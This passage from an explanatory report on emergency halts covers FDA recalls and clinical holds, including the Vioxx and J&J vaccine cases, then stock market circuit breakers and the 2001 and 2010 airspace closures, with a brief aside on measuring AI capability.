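| Pause in use | Giving patients a product already on sale | Usually a recommendation to doctors or a request to the company |
| Recall | Stock already shipped or sold | Order for vaccines, gene therapies and controlled substances; request for other drugs |
| Withdrawal of approval | All legal sale of the drug | Order, but normally only after offering the company a hearing |

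FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives officials who impose a clinical hold by telephone 30 days to explain it in writing. During a hold, the trial can't recruit anyone new, and patients already in it normally come off the drug. The FDA can impose a hold because the trial poses an unreasonable risk of injury, or because the company hasn't supplied enough data to judge the risk. Its letter lists the deficiencies, whereas German utilities never got such a list for their reactors in 2011. Once the company has answered every deficiency, the FDA has 30 days to decide whether the trial may go ahead.

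The FDA can order recalls of only some products. Its *Regulatory Procedures Manual* lists them, including food, medical devices, controlled substances such as opioids, and biological products such as vaccines and gene therapies. The list does not include ordinary prescription and over-the-counter drugs. For those, the FDA can formally request a recall, usually once it has enough evidence to seize the product or go to court. Staff prepare two press statements in advance, one for a company that agrees and one for a company that refuses.

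Some companies refuse recall requests anyway. In January 2017 the FDA contacted the maker of Hyland's homeopathic teething tablets about a recall, because the tablets contained inconsistent amounts of belladonna, a poisonous plant. The agency had more than 400 reports of harm to children, including deaths. A month later the company still hadn't agreed (Brennan, 2017, *House Bill Seeks to Add Mandatory Drug Recall Authority to FDA's Arsenal*), and it did not recall the tablets until April. The House bill to give the FDA mandatory drug recall authority failed. A newer bill, the *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives), would extend the FDA's mandatory recall power from controlled substances to all drugs. It went to committee in March 2026.

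Withdrawing a drug's approval is slow because a hearing must come first. eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* contains one exception, which lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services suspend approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards if a drug is an imminent hazard. In 1977 the Secretary used this exception to suspend approval of phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. Doctors and patients who wanted to keep the drug sued in *Forsham v. Califano* and lost. No Secretary appears to have used the power against a drug since. Most dangerous drugs leave the market because their makers withdraw them.

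### Tylenol, 1982

At the end of September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of Extra-Strength Tylenol, a common painkiller, that somebody had filled with cyanide. Investigators linked the deaths to Tylenol within about a day, and Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary made the drug, recalled one batch of about 93,000 bottles on 30 September. The poisoned bottles turned out to come from different factories, so the poisoner had probably tampered with them in shops.

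Johnson & Johnson did not recall Tylenol nationally until 5 October 1982, after a report of strychnine in capsules in California, though business schools teach its response as a model of decisiveness. The recall covered about 31 million bottles, worth more than $100 million. James Burke, the company's chief executive, later said that the FBI had opposed a national recall because it might show the poisoner that one person could bring down a large company. The FDA had worried that a recall would cause more alarm than it relieved.

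Tylenol capsules were back on sale by the end of the year in a glued box, with a plastic band around the cap and foil across the mouth of the bottle. That November, the FDA required tamper-resistant packaging for most over-the-counter drugs. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market had fallen from about 35% to 8%, but within a year it was back near 30%. As with the Boeing 787's batteries, Johnson & Johnson could restart without knowing the cause, and police never charged anyone with the murders. But in 1986 a woman in New York state died after taking a poisoned Tylenol capsule, and the company stopped selling over-the-counter drugs in capsules.

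The recall was expensive, but it didn't require the company to admit doing anything wrong. Merck's position with Vioxx was much more awkward.

### Vioxx, 2004

In 1999, Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller that was gentler on the stomach than older drugs. The next year it published a trial in about 8,000 arthritis patients. Half took Vioxx and half took naproxen, an older painkiller. In the final count, 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen.

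The trial had no placebo group, so patients on Vioxx could have had more heart attacks than those on naproxen either because Vioxx caused them or because naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. But naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, whereas aspirin, which doctors prescribe for this purpose, prevents perhaps a quarter. The FDA spent more than a year negotiating with Merck over a warning, which reached the label in April 2002. The agency had no power to order such changes until 2007, when Congress granted it, partly because of Vioxx.

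A second trial settled the question, although Merck had designed it to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Unlike the first, it compared the drug with a placebo. Among about 2,600 patients, 46 on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other serious clotting event, against 26 on the placebo. In September 2004, the trial's outside safety board recommended stopping it. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September, about a week after that recommendation and nearly four years after the first trial.

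David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, and colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease in the United States during its 64 months on sale. If the cases were spread evenly, roughly 60,000 to 100,000 came after Merck published the first trial. The estimate relies on applying risks measured in trials to millions of ordinary patients, and Merck disputed it. But when Peter Jüni and colleagues at the University of Bern pooled the trials, they found that the evidence available by the end of 2000 already showed about twice the normal risk of a heart attack.

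Vioxx may still have been right for some patients. In February 2005 an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 to let it return to the market, since some patients couldn't tolerate the alternatives. Merck never brought the drug back, and in 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits.

Doctors' reports of side effects could hardly have revealed this problem. Based on the second trial's figures, Vioxx caused about one extra serious event for every 140 people who took it for a year. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one more would have had no reason to suspect the painkiller.

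### Six clots in nearly seven million doses

A side effect is easier to notice when it is a rare illness. On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, less than seven weeks after its authorisation. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) cited six cases of a severe blood clot among more than 6.8 million doses. Neither agency ordered a halt, but federal vaccination sites stopped using the vaccine at once and the states followed.

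The cases came to light through a system where doctors, patients and manufacturers report illnesses that follow vaccination. A report doesn't show that the vaccine caused the illness, because some people would have fallen ill anyway. Analysts therefore compare the reports with a background rate, which is how often the illness occurs without the vaccine. They take this rate mostly from hospital and insurance records.

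All six patients had a clot in the veins that drain blood from the brain. Estimates of the normal rate of these clots ranged from about 2 to 16 cases per million people a year, which implies between one and four cases among 6.8 million people over two weeks. If the expected number was four, six or more cases would occur by chance about one time in five, so this comparison alone was weak grounds for stopping a vaccine in a pandemic.

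The patients also had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. People very rarely have both problems at once, so even six cases stood out. Six days earlier, European regulators had linked the same combination to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) at first missed the unusual clots because it counted clots of all kinds together. By 10 March it had 30 reports among about 5 million people who had received the AstraZeneca vaccine, and it announced that this rate was no higher than in the general population (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022, *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*). The comparison was correct, but ordinary clots are common enough to hide a few unusual ones.

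The American pause also had a practical purpose. Doctors usually treat clots with heparin, which could make this condition worse. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's acting head, told reporters the agencies had needed to alert the public. The Hospitalist reported that they also wanted to give doctors time to learn about the condition.

By 23 April a search for further cases had found 15, all in women and most of them under 50. Three of the women had died. The CDC's advisers voted 10 to 4 that the benefits outweighed the risk, and the agencies lifted the pause that day, after 11 days by Advisory Board (2021)'s count. They required a new warning in the vaccine's fact sheets but no change to the vaccine. In May 2022, however, the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take another kind.

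### Whether the pauses put people off vaccines

Critics feared that the pauses would frighten people away from all COVID-19 vaccines, which could kill many more people than the clots. American surveys showed little sign of this. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, analysed answers from 56,193 unvaccinated people between 30 March and 13 May 2021. The share who were hesitant rose by 0.7 percentage points per day before the pause and 0.4 points per day during it, then stopped rising. Much of the rise probably came from keen people getting vaccinated and leaving the unvaccinated group, rather than from people changing their minds. Among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, however, hesitancy had been falling before the pause and rose during it.

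Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J and J vaccine pause* (2021) describes a survey that returned to 1,143 unvaccinated people a few days into the pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Their attitudes were stable, with a slight shift in favour of vaccination.

People did lose confidence in the paused vaccine. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, showed the CDC's web page to two online groups, of 271 and 286 unvaccinated adults. Nearly half of each group felt less confident that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe, but about two-thirds had not changed their view of COVID-19 vaccines in general. The page mentioned only "a small number of reports" of clots. When asked to guess the number, 69% of the first group, who were neutral or hostile towards the vaccines, said 100 or more,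 as did 47% of the second group. There were six reports, and the CDC could have avoided some of this alarm by saying so on the page.

Kohler (2022) reached a very different conclusion in *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, a Stanford undergraduate thesis. Kohler modelled the vaccine as a new technology spreading through the population, and estimated that the pause reduced first doses by 1.2 million a week, leaving 11 million fewer Americans vaccinated by mid-June. This could have led to as many as 500 additional deaths from COVID-19, far more than the clots would have caused.

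This estimate depends on how quickly vaccinations would have slowed without the pause. They were falling by late April, but Northwestern's researchers noted that the people who most wanted a vaccine were rapidly getting one. If the model assumes demand ran out a few weeks later than it really would have, the estimate attributes to the pause a decline that would have happened anyway. Kohler found a similar drop for every manufacturer and inferred that distrust had spread from one vaccine to the others. A general shortage of willing people would produce the same pattern and fits the surveys better.

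Europe provides a cleaner test because some countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021 and others did not. Jain and Lorgelly compared the change in vaccination in 19 countries that paused with the change in 9 that did not, a method called difference-in-differences. Uptake of first doses was 0.52% lower in the countries that paused, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.86).

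Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to people's intentions and did find an effect. In *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, based on a survey of 35,390 people in 28 countries, suspending the vaccine raised the hesitant share by 6.8 percentage points, compared with a survey average of 22.8%. Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker (2023), in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, probably used the same survey but compared one week with the next. They found a rise of 4 points that lasted about a week, mostly among people with little trust in science. Those with high trust hardly reacted. *Stemming the tide of distrust*, an American study, found a similar divide. The pause had strongly influenced 23% of its unvaccinated respondents, and people who reacted this way were more likely to doubt that the vaccines worked at all.

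These findings conflict less than they seem to. A person who told a pollster in March that they were unlikely to take a vaccine may well have taken one in May. Vaccines were also scarce in Europe that spring, so a dose that one person declined could go to another, and uptake figures would not show a modest drop in the number of people willing to be vaccinated. Jain and Lorgelly adjusted for supply, but they left out Denmark and Norway, which never resumed using the vaccine. Both comparisons may also underestimate the effect of the suspensions, because people in countries that kept using the vaccine could read about suspensions in neighbouring countries. Carrieri and colleagues cite research in eight countries which found that hesitancy rose partly in response to other countries' bans.

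The pauses probably caused brief worry and lasting damage to the two vaccines concerned. They did little harm to vaccination as a whole, partly because people could get a different vaccine. In Italy, according to research that Carrieri and colleagues cite, people switched from AstraZeneca's vaccine to Pfizer's.

### Elevidys, 2025

Families of boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy had no comparable alternative. The disease destroys muscle, and most boys who have it can't walk by their early teens. Elevidys, a gene therapy for the disease, is made by the American company Sarepta. Doctors give one infusion of a modified virus that carries a gene into the muscles. Nobody can remove the treatment afterwards, so a halt protects only patients who have not yet had it.

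Sarepta announced one death after treatment with Elevidys, its gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in March 2025 and another in June. Both patients were boys who could no longer walk, and both had acute liver failure. In June, the company stopped supplying Elevidys for patients who could not walk. Then a 51-year-old man died in an early trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy, for another muscle disease. Sarepta stated in its *Duchenne Community Letter* (2025) that on 3 July it had told the FDA of his death. The public learned of it from the media on 17 July, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Sarepta halts Elevidys shipments following FDA pressure*.

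On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, and the company refused, the patient group PPMD (2025) told families that evening. Sarepta argued that its data showed no new danger to boys who could still walk, according to Myshko (2025) in *FDA Wants Elevidys Off the Market. Sarepta Said No*. It also objected that one of the three patients who had died, a man, had received a different product, at a different dose, made by a different process. But all three had died of liver failure after receiving the same type of virus, according to AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025). Acute liver failure is rare, so three cases among so few patients were hard to dismiss.

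Elevidys is a biological product, so the FDA could do more than ask. The statute published by GovInfo requires the government to order an immediate recall of any quantity of such a product that presents an imminent or substantial hazard. The agency may not have thought its evidence met that standard, or it may have expected a request to be faster than a legal fight. The same day, it did use the powers that were easiest to use, putting Sarepta's trials for the other muscle disease on clinical hold and revoking a designation meant to ease the approval of related therapies.

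Sarepta gave in three days later, on 21 July, announcing that it would pause all American shipments from the close of business the next day so it had time to answer the FDA's questions and finish new safety labelling, according to PPMD's *Update on ELEVIDYS Shipments in the U.S* (2025). The company still needed the agency's approval for that label and for its other therapies, which probably influenced its decision more than the request itself.

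The full pause lasted about a week. The FDA was also investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil. After the agency and the Brazilian authorities concluded that Elevidys had not caused his death, the FDA recommended resuming shipments for patients who could walk. AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025) reported that shipments for other patients would remain on hold while the FDA investigated the two earlier deaths. That November, the FDA limited its approval of Elevidys to patients who can walk and added its strongest warning to the label, for liver failure.

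## Automatic trading halts in financial markets since 1987

American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls 7% below its previous close. Traders call this rule a circuit breaker. It is the purest kind of standby halt, because it takes effect automatically at a published threshold that officials agreed on years earlier. In 1914, by contrast, the governors of the New York Stock Exchange had to vote at the last minute on whether to halt trading. Economists still disagree about whether circuit breakers calm a panic or speed it up.

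### The crash of 1987 and the Brady report

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 508 points, or 22.6%, in one day. Some of the selling was mechanical, because many large funds followed a strategy called portfolio insurance, which meant selling stock index futures whenever share prices fell. These futures, contracts whose value follows a stock index, traded in Chicago, while the shares traded in New York. When futures became cheaper than shares, other traders bought the futures and sold the shares, which pushed down share prices in New York and triggered more selling by the funds using portfolio insurance.

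President Reagan appointed the banker Nicholas Brady to investigate the 1987 crash. Brady's Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) recommended circuit breakers that would work across all the connected markets. WatersTechnology's *Brady Panel Recommendations Leave Room For Interpretation* picked out two themes of the task force's report: that shares, options and futures were really one market, and that the crash got worse because trading halts, overloaded computers or unanswered telephones kept people from reaching it.

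Planned halts were a response to lost access to markets. The halts of 1987 had come without warning, at different times in different places. Staff of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee of regulators, explained in 1998 that planned halts were meant to replace these improvised ones.

### Setting the trigger

The first rules, adopted in 1988, stopped trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400, according to Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?* At the time, 250 points was about 12% of the index. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers* reported that by 1996, after share prices had risen, a drop of only 4.1% would have halted trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, wanted halts only in declines of "historic proportions".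 The exchanges shortened the halts and then, in early 1997, raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points.

In *Circuit Breakers*, a commentary dated 14 October 1997, Federal Reserve governor Susan Phillips questioned the common view that the rules for halting trading were a success. She pointed out that nobody had ever used them, so nobody had tried to restart the markets after a halt.

The first test came 13 days later, on 27 October, when the Dow fell 350 points in about five hours and the exchanges stopped trading for half an hour. After they reopened, it fell another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which ended trading for the day. The Dow had lost 554 points, or 7.2%, less than a third of the percentage fall in 1987. The next day prices fell again at first, then rallied to close 4.71% higher, according to the SEC.

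Traders may have rushed to sell before the second halt, or they may have been making sales that the first halt had delayed by half an hour. Either way, the rule had closed the market over a fall that buyers largely reversed within a day. In 1998 the exchanges switched from point triggers to percentage triggers and set the first at 10%.

The threshold for halting the whole market turned out to be too high for the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell as much as 9.2% and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The circuit breaker worked as designed and was not triggered, but most people in the industry thought afterwards that it should have stopped trading, according to IEX (2020), which runs a stock exchange. A much smaller halt may have helped. An automatic rule at the Chicago futures exchange paused trading in the main S&P 500 contract for five seconds, and the contract's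 price began to recover soon afterwards. By then some shares had traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled trades at prices more than 60% from their pre-crash levels.

Regulators and exchanges responded with Limit Up-Limit Down, a system of price bands for single stocks that they began to introduce in 2013. For large companies the band is normally 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. A share that has averaged $100 can therefore trade only between $95 and $105. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The band moves with the average, so a share can still lose half its value in a day, but it can't drop from $100 to a cent in a few seconds.

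The exchanges also lowered the triggers for market-wide halts and based them on the S&P 500 instead of the Dow, which covers far fewer companies. They ran these rules as a pilot until the SEC made them permanent in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022).

### A worked example

NYSE's *MWCB FAQ* lists three triggers: falls in the S&P 500 of 7%, 13% and 20% from the previous day's close. If the index closed at 6,000 points yesterday, today's triggers are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800 points.

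| Fall | Points lost | Index level | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 420 | 5,580 | All trading in shares and share options, for at least 15 minutes |
| 13% | 780 | 5,220 | The same again |
| 20% | 1,200 | 4,800 | All trading in shares and share options, for the rest of the day |

Suppose the index reaches 5,580 at 10 a.m. Trading stops until 10:15, when each share reopens through an auction that sets a single price for the waiting orders. Futures on the index resume five minutes before the shares, so traders have some idea what prices to expect. If the index recovers and then falls to 5,580 again, trading continues, because the 7% trigger works only once a day. The next halt comes at 5,220, but only before 3:25 p.m. After that, only a fall to 4,800 stops trading before the 4 p.m. close.

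The calculation restarts every morning, so an index that lost 6.9% on each of three days would fall from 6,000 to about 4,842, a loss of 19%, without triggering a halt. Circuit breakers defend against sudden falls but not long declines.

### The argument for stopping

*Critical Market Crashes* describes the usual argument for halts, which is that they give brokers time to reach their clients, take new instructions and collect more margin. Margin is the cash that investors must put up when they trade with borrowed money, and they owe more of it when prices fall. If the cash doesn't arrive, the broker sells their shares, which pushes prices down further. Traders can also use the time to check whether the news behind a fall is true, or whether the fall began with a mistaken order.

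A halt may also bring in buyers. When prices fall fast, an investor who thinks shares are cheap can't tell what price an order will get, so waiting is safer. The economists Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein argued in 1991 that a halt can solve this problem, because exchanges can announce how many shares are for sale and let buyers respond before any shares trade.

*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a falling market to a run on a bank. Each investor sells because others are selling, although all of them might do better by waiting. Depositors faced the same problem in 1933, and closing the banks gave the government time to deal with it. A stock exchange offers investors much less reassurance, because nobody guarantees share prices when trading resumes.

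Opponents argue that a halt traps people with good reasons to sell and delays a fall that will happen anyway. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy reviewed the theory and found that most models support uninterrupted trading. *Critical Market Crashes* adds that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and suffered some of the largest losses. This is weak evidence, since countries with unstable markets may be more likely to adopt strict rules.

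### The magnet effect

The most serious objection to circuit breakers is that they might cause the panic selling that triggers them, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose the market is down 6%, and investors still want to sell enough shares to push it down another 1%. They would normally sell half now and half in the afternoon, to get better prices. The market would be down 6.5% at lunchtime, and good news might then persuade them to keep the rest. But if they fear a halt at 7%, they may sell everything now, which takes the fall to 7% and stops trading.

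*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) uses a mathematical model to show how circuit breakers can increase volatility. Traders who may lose the chance to trade later place their orders earlier, even at worse prices, and prices swing more because the orders are bunched together. The paper then adds a smaller "satellite" market to the model, with a circuit breaker that would halt trading in both markets. Some traders move to the satellite, so prices become steadier in the main market and more volatile in the satellite. Anyone who measured only the main market would wrongly conclude that the rule had calmed trading.

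Thirty years later, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled why investors want to get out at all. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, explains the reasoning:

1. During a halt, investors can't adjust their holdings, whatever news arrives.
2. Holding shares through a halt is therefore riskier than holding them while the market is open, especially when the news is changing quickly.
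3. As a halt becomes more likely, some investors want to hold fewer shares.
4. Somebody else must hold those shares instead, and will take them only at a lower price.
5. The lower price brings the halt closer, so still more investors want to sell.

The model predicts that as an index approaches the trigger, prices will swing more, sharp falls will become more likely than sharp rises, and trading will increase. Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on S&P 500 futures trading from 2013 to 2020, measuring at each moment how far the market was from the nearest trigger. All three predictions held, and volatility rose at an increasing rate as the market neared the trigger.

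This supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because a market close to the trigger has already fallen sharply that day, and prices usually swing more on such days with or without a circuit breaker. The acceleration near the threshold is harder to explain this way, but the market has come that close on only a few days.

In Chen and colleagues' model, circuit breakers can leave investors better or worse off, depending on how much of the trading is useful sharing of risk and how much is misguided speculation.

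*Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviewed earlier work and found no consensus. Studies of shares in Taiwan and South Korea found that prices sped up towards their daily limits, while a study of US Treasury bond futures found that prices tended to turn back. Price limits on one share or bond also differ from a market-wide halt because traders can still sell everything else.

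Laboratory markets avoid some of these problems because researchers can run the same market with and without a halt. In a study published in 2001, Lucy Ackert, Bryan Church and Narayanan Jayaraman did this with nine small markets. Participants traded earlier when they faced a possible closure, as Subrahmanyam had predicted, but prices strayed no further from the asset's true value. Laboratory participants have little money at stake, so the results show that people will hurry to trade before a closure but are weaker evidence of how far a real market would fall.

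*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found in computer simulations that circuit breakers and price limits prevented falls about equally well when they had the same settings. A weakness of such simulations is that the traders in them panic only if they are programmed to.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the previous year. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index fell far enough to trigger both halts on the first day and again on 7 January, when the second halt came within about two minutes of the market reopening. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

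The design made a magnet effect very likely. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would end trading until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had to sell immediately. The first trigger was also too close to ordinary movements in a volatile market. Hui Chen, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Vereckey that a country like China should use a wider band than the United States, not a narrower one. Wang, Kim and colleagues studied both days in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* and also judged the halts a failure.

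Investors had reasons to sell that week besides the circuit breaker. The currency was falling, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Share prices rose the day after the regulators dropped the rule, but fell by about 5% on the following Monday. The rule probably deepened the losses on two days, but dropping it did not end the sell-off.

### The four American halts of March 2020

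COVID-19 triggered the American circuit breaker four times in ten days, according to the exchanges' own review, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The circuit breaker had last stopped the market in 1997.

| Date | 7% trigger reached | After trading resumed | Fall by the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | Recovered to 5.5% down, then fell | 7.6% |
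| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | Recovered a little, then fell | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | Fell, recovered, then fell late in the day | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | Fell further, then recovered | 5.2% |

On 16 March 2020, trading stopped one second after the market opened, before most of the shares in the index had traded. No official could have acted that fast or checked in that time whether a halt was a good idea. The index did not reach the 13% trigger for a second halt on any of the four days with halts that month.

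The exchanges concluded that the system had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), their trade body, found that selling pressure eased after the halts and saw no magnet effect. Both were assessing a system that exchanges themselves run. An independent study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, was also favourable on balance, but its findings were more mixed. Immediately after trading resumed, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and more people bought the shares that had fallen hardest, as Greenwald and Stein's argument would predict.

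The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy found that prices fell faster as they approached the level that triggers a halt. Hui Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was breaking down before the halts, and thinks it would probably have been fine without them.

March 2020 is a poor test of the magnet effect because it offers only one relevant case. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after most of the fall had happened overnight, while the stock exchanges were shut. Only the halt on 18 March came after the market had fallen towards the trigger during the day, over about two hours.

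Overnight trading offers better evidence for Subrahmanyam's satellite market. At that time, S&P 500 futures could not fall more than 5% overnight, and they reached that limit before each of the first three halts. According to the trading firm Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers*, total trading in products that follow the index then halved, while the share going through the largest fund tracking the index rose from an average of 4% to 20%. Traders who could not use their usual market went to a smaller one, as New York's brokers did in 1914. The futures exchange widened its overnight limit to 7% that October.

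The halts probably did not end the sell-off. Each one gave traders 15 minutes to think but did not change the bad news they were reacting to, and the index closed below the 7% trigger on three of the four days. Its large gains that month came after central banks and governments promised help. It rose 6% on 17 March, for example, after the Federal Reserve announced a new lending facility.

### Frequent halts in South Korea and Indonesia

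South Korea has recently used its circuit breakers more than almost any other country. On 6 November 2026 the Korea Exchange stopped trading in its main market for 20 minutes after the KOSPI index fell more than 8% in the first three minutes. The halt was the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

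The exchange also has a milder measure called a sidecar, which suspends computer-driven "program" trading for five minutes when futures prices move sharply. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, reported that the KOSPI market had 49 sidecars by late September, compared with 26 during all of the 2008 financial crisis. On two days in late July, shares kept falling after a sidecar until they triggered a full halt. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, reports that critics blame a magnet effect and say orders pile up during the suspension. The United States scrapped its sidecars in 1999. But the economist Shin Se-don told Lee that the market had been badly overheated and had to fall. If that is right, no trading rule could have prevented the fall, and the number of halts reflects Korean share prices more than the rules.

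Some of the falls reversed quickly. The smaller KOSDAQ market triggered a circuit breaker on 15 October and closed more than 7% down, but by the next afternoon it had risen 5.27%, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026). Other falls continued after a halt. On 16 October, Indonesia's exchange halted trading when its index fell 8% at the opening. MSCI, a company whose indexes guide many international investors, had just warned that it might stop classing the country as an emerging market. The index was more than 10% down soon after trading resumed (Tasyarani, *IDX down more than 10% after MSCI stock market warning*, 2026), and it closed down 11.6%. A pause couldn't help much because investors had already understood the warning.

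The following Monday, in the middle of the crisis, the Indonesian exchange cut the most that any share could fall in a day from 15% to 7%, and the index still lost another 3.6%, according to AsiaOne's *Indonesian exchange seeks to calm market after record 2-day rout* (2026). The tighter limit probably stopped some panic selling. But investors also learned that the exchange may make it harder to sell just when they most want to, which gives them a reason to sell earlier next time.

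### What a circuit breaker depends on

An automatic halt needs a measure that everyone accepts and can see at all times. The S&P 500 is such a measure, whereas AI companies still dispute how to measure a model's capability. Even with the S&P 500, the exchanges worried about relying on one company's calculation, and their Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group recommended that a separate organisation also calculate the index. The index also measures panic only indirectly, through prices. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests that a trigger based on volatility would weaken the magnet effect. Such a trigger would probably also be harder for ordinary investors to follow, and therefore to trust.

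The halt must also reach every place where people trade. The many stock exchanges in the United States are all subject to the same rule and receive the same electronic message. In 1987, the exchanges in New York and Chicago had no such arrangement.

Investors accept these halts partly because the harm is usually small and reversible. A person who can't sell for 15 minutes still owns the shares, and the price may recover. An investor who has borrowed heavily is less safe, because their broker may sell everything before the price recovers. If a trade was plainly a mistake, the exchanges can cancel it, as they did in 2010. Because a false alarm usually does little harm, the trigger can be sensitive enough to sometimes go off without cause.

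Trading also restarts automatically, without anyone having to prove that the market is safe. The need to prove safety kept Japanese reactors and the 737 MAX idle for so long. Automatic restarts work only because the exchanges rehearse them. They test the system four times a year, and in 2019 they practised for the first time how they would open on the day after a 20% fall. Although the rule had been in force in some form for 31 years, they discovered only while preparing for that test that they had different plans for reopening, and that one of the systems that publish share prices would have rejected the official closing prices.

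## Closing the airspace in 2001 and 2010

On 11 September 2001 American air traffic managers cleared the country's skies of civilian aircraft in under three hours, although nobody had planned for such an attack. In April 2010 ash from an Icelandic volcano closed much of Europe's airspace for about six days, because the international guidance for pilots was to avoid ash completely. Like a stock market circuit breaker, the ash rule worked without anyone having to judge how serious the danger was. But a circuit breaker lets trading restart after 15 minutes. The ash rule allowed flights again only when the ash had gone, and the volcano kept erupting until late May.

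### Who ordered the landing

Hijackers crashed airliners into the two towers of the World Trade Center at 8:46 and 9:03 a.m. Regional air traffic control centres ordered the first halts. The 9/11 Commission found that Boston's centre stopped departures from its airports after the second crash and that New York's centre closed its airspace to all aircraft at 9:05.

At about 9:25 a manager at the FAA's Command Center in Virginia, which coordinates air traffic nationally, asked headquarters whether to stop every take-off in the country. While executives discussed it, the Command Center gave the order itself. At 9:42 its staff learned from the news that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon, and Ben Sliney, the national operations manager, ordered all aircraft to land at the nearest airport. Sliney had worked in aviation for more than 35 years but was on his first day in the job, according to KYW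 Newsradio.

Other accounts attribute the decision to more senior officials. AIN (2007), an aviation news service, credited the national ground stop to Norman Mineta, the transportation secretary, and Jane Garvey, the head of the FAA. The Commission's version is more credible, because its staff used recordings from that morning and interviewed the people involved. In both versions, New York's controllers acted about 20 minutes before anyone issued a national order.

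About 4,500 aircraft were in the air. Controllers redirected more than 1,100 of them in the first 15 minutes, according to a USA Today reconstruction reproduced in *Fingerprint matching to start 9/11*. That is 220 times the normal rate of about 20 an hour. Nearly three-quarters of the aircraft landed within an hour. The last commercial and private flights were down by 12:16 p.m., according to FAA records cited in *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), although AIN put the last landings after 2 p.m.

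Some of this was luck. The weather was excellent, and most of the morning's flights from the West Coast had not yet left. Had the order come in late afternoon, as many as 7,500 aircraft would have had to land.

Controllers had never cleared the entire airspace before Sliney asked them to, but they knew how to do each part of the job. The FAA had controlled departure times and routes from a central office since the 1970s to relieve congestion, and controllers diverted aircraft every day because of storms or emergencies. Pilots were already in radio contact with controllers and used to following their instructions.

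The halt came too late to stop any of the four hijacked aircraft, the last of which had taken off at 8:42. But landing every aircraft was sensible on the evidence officials had. They didn't know that there were only four hijackings, and they wrongly suspected that a Delta flight had also been hijacked and that the airliner that had hit the first tower was still flying toward Washington.

### The Cold War plan and the conference calls

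A plan for clearing the sky, called SCATANA, had existed since 1971. It let the military take control of the airspace if Soviet bombers approached. AIN reported that FAA officials probably didn't know about it, although the agency had grounded civil aircraft for defence exercises at least three times.

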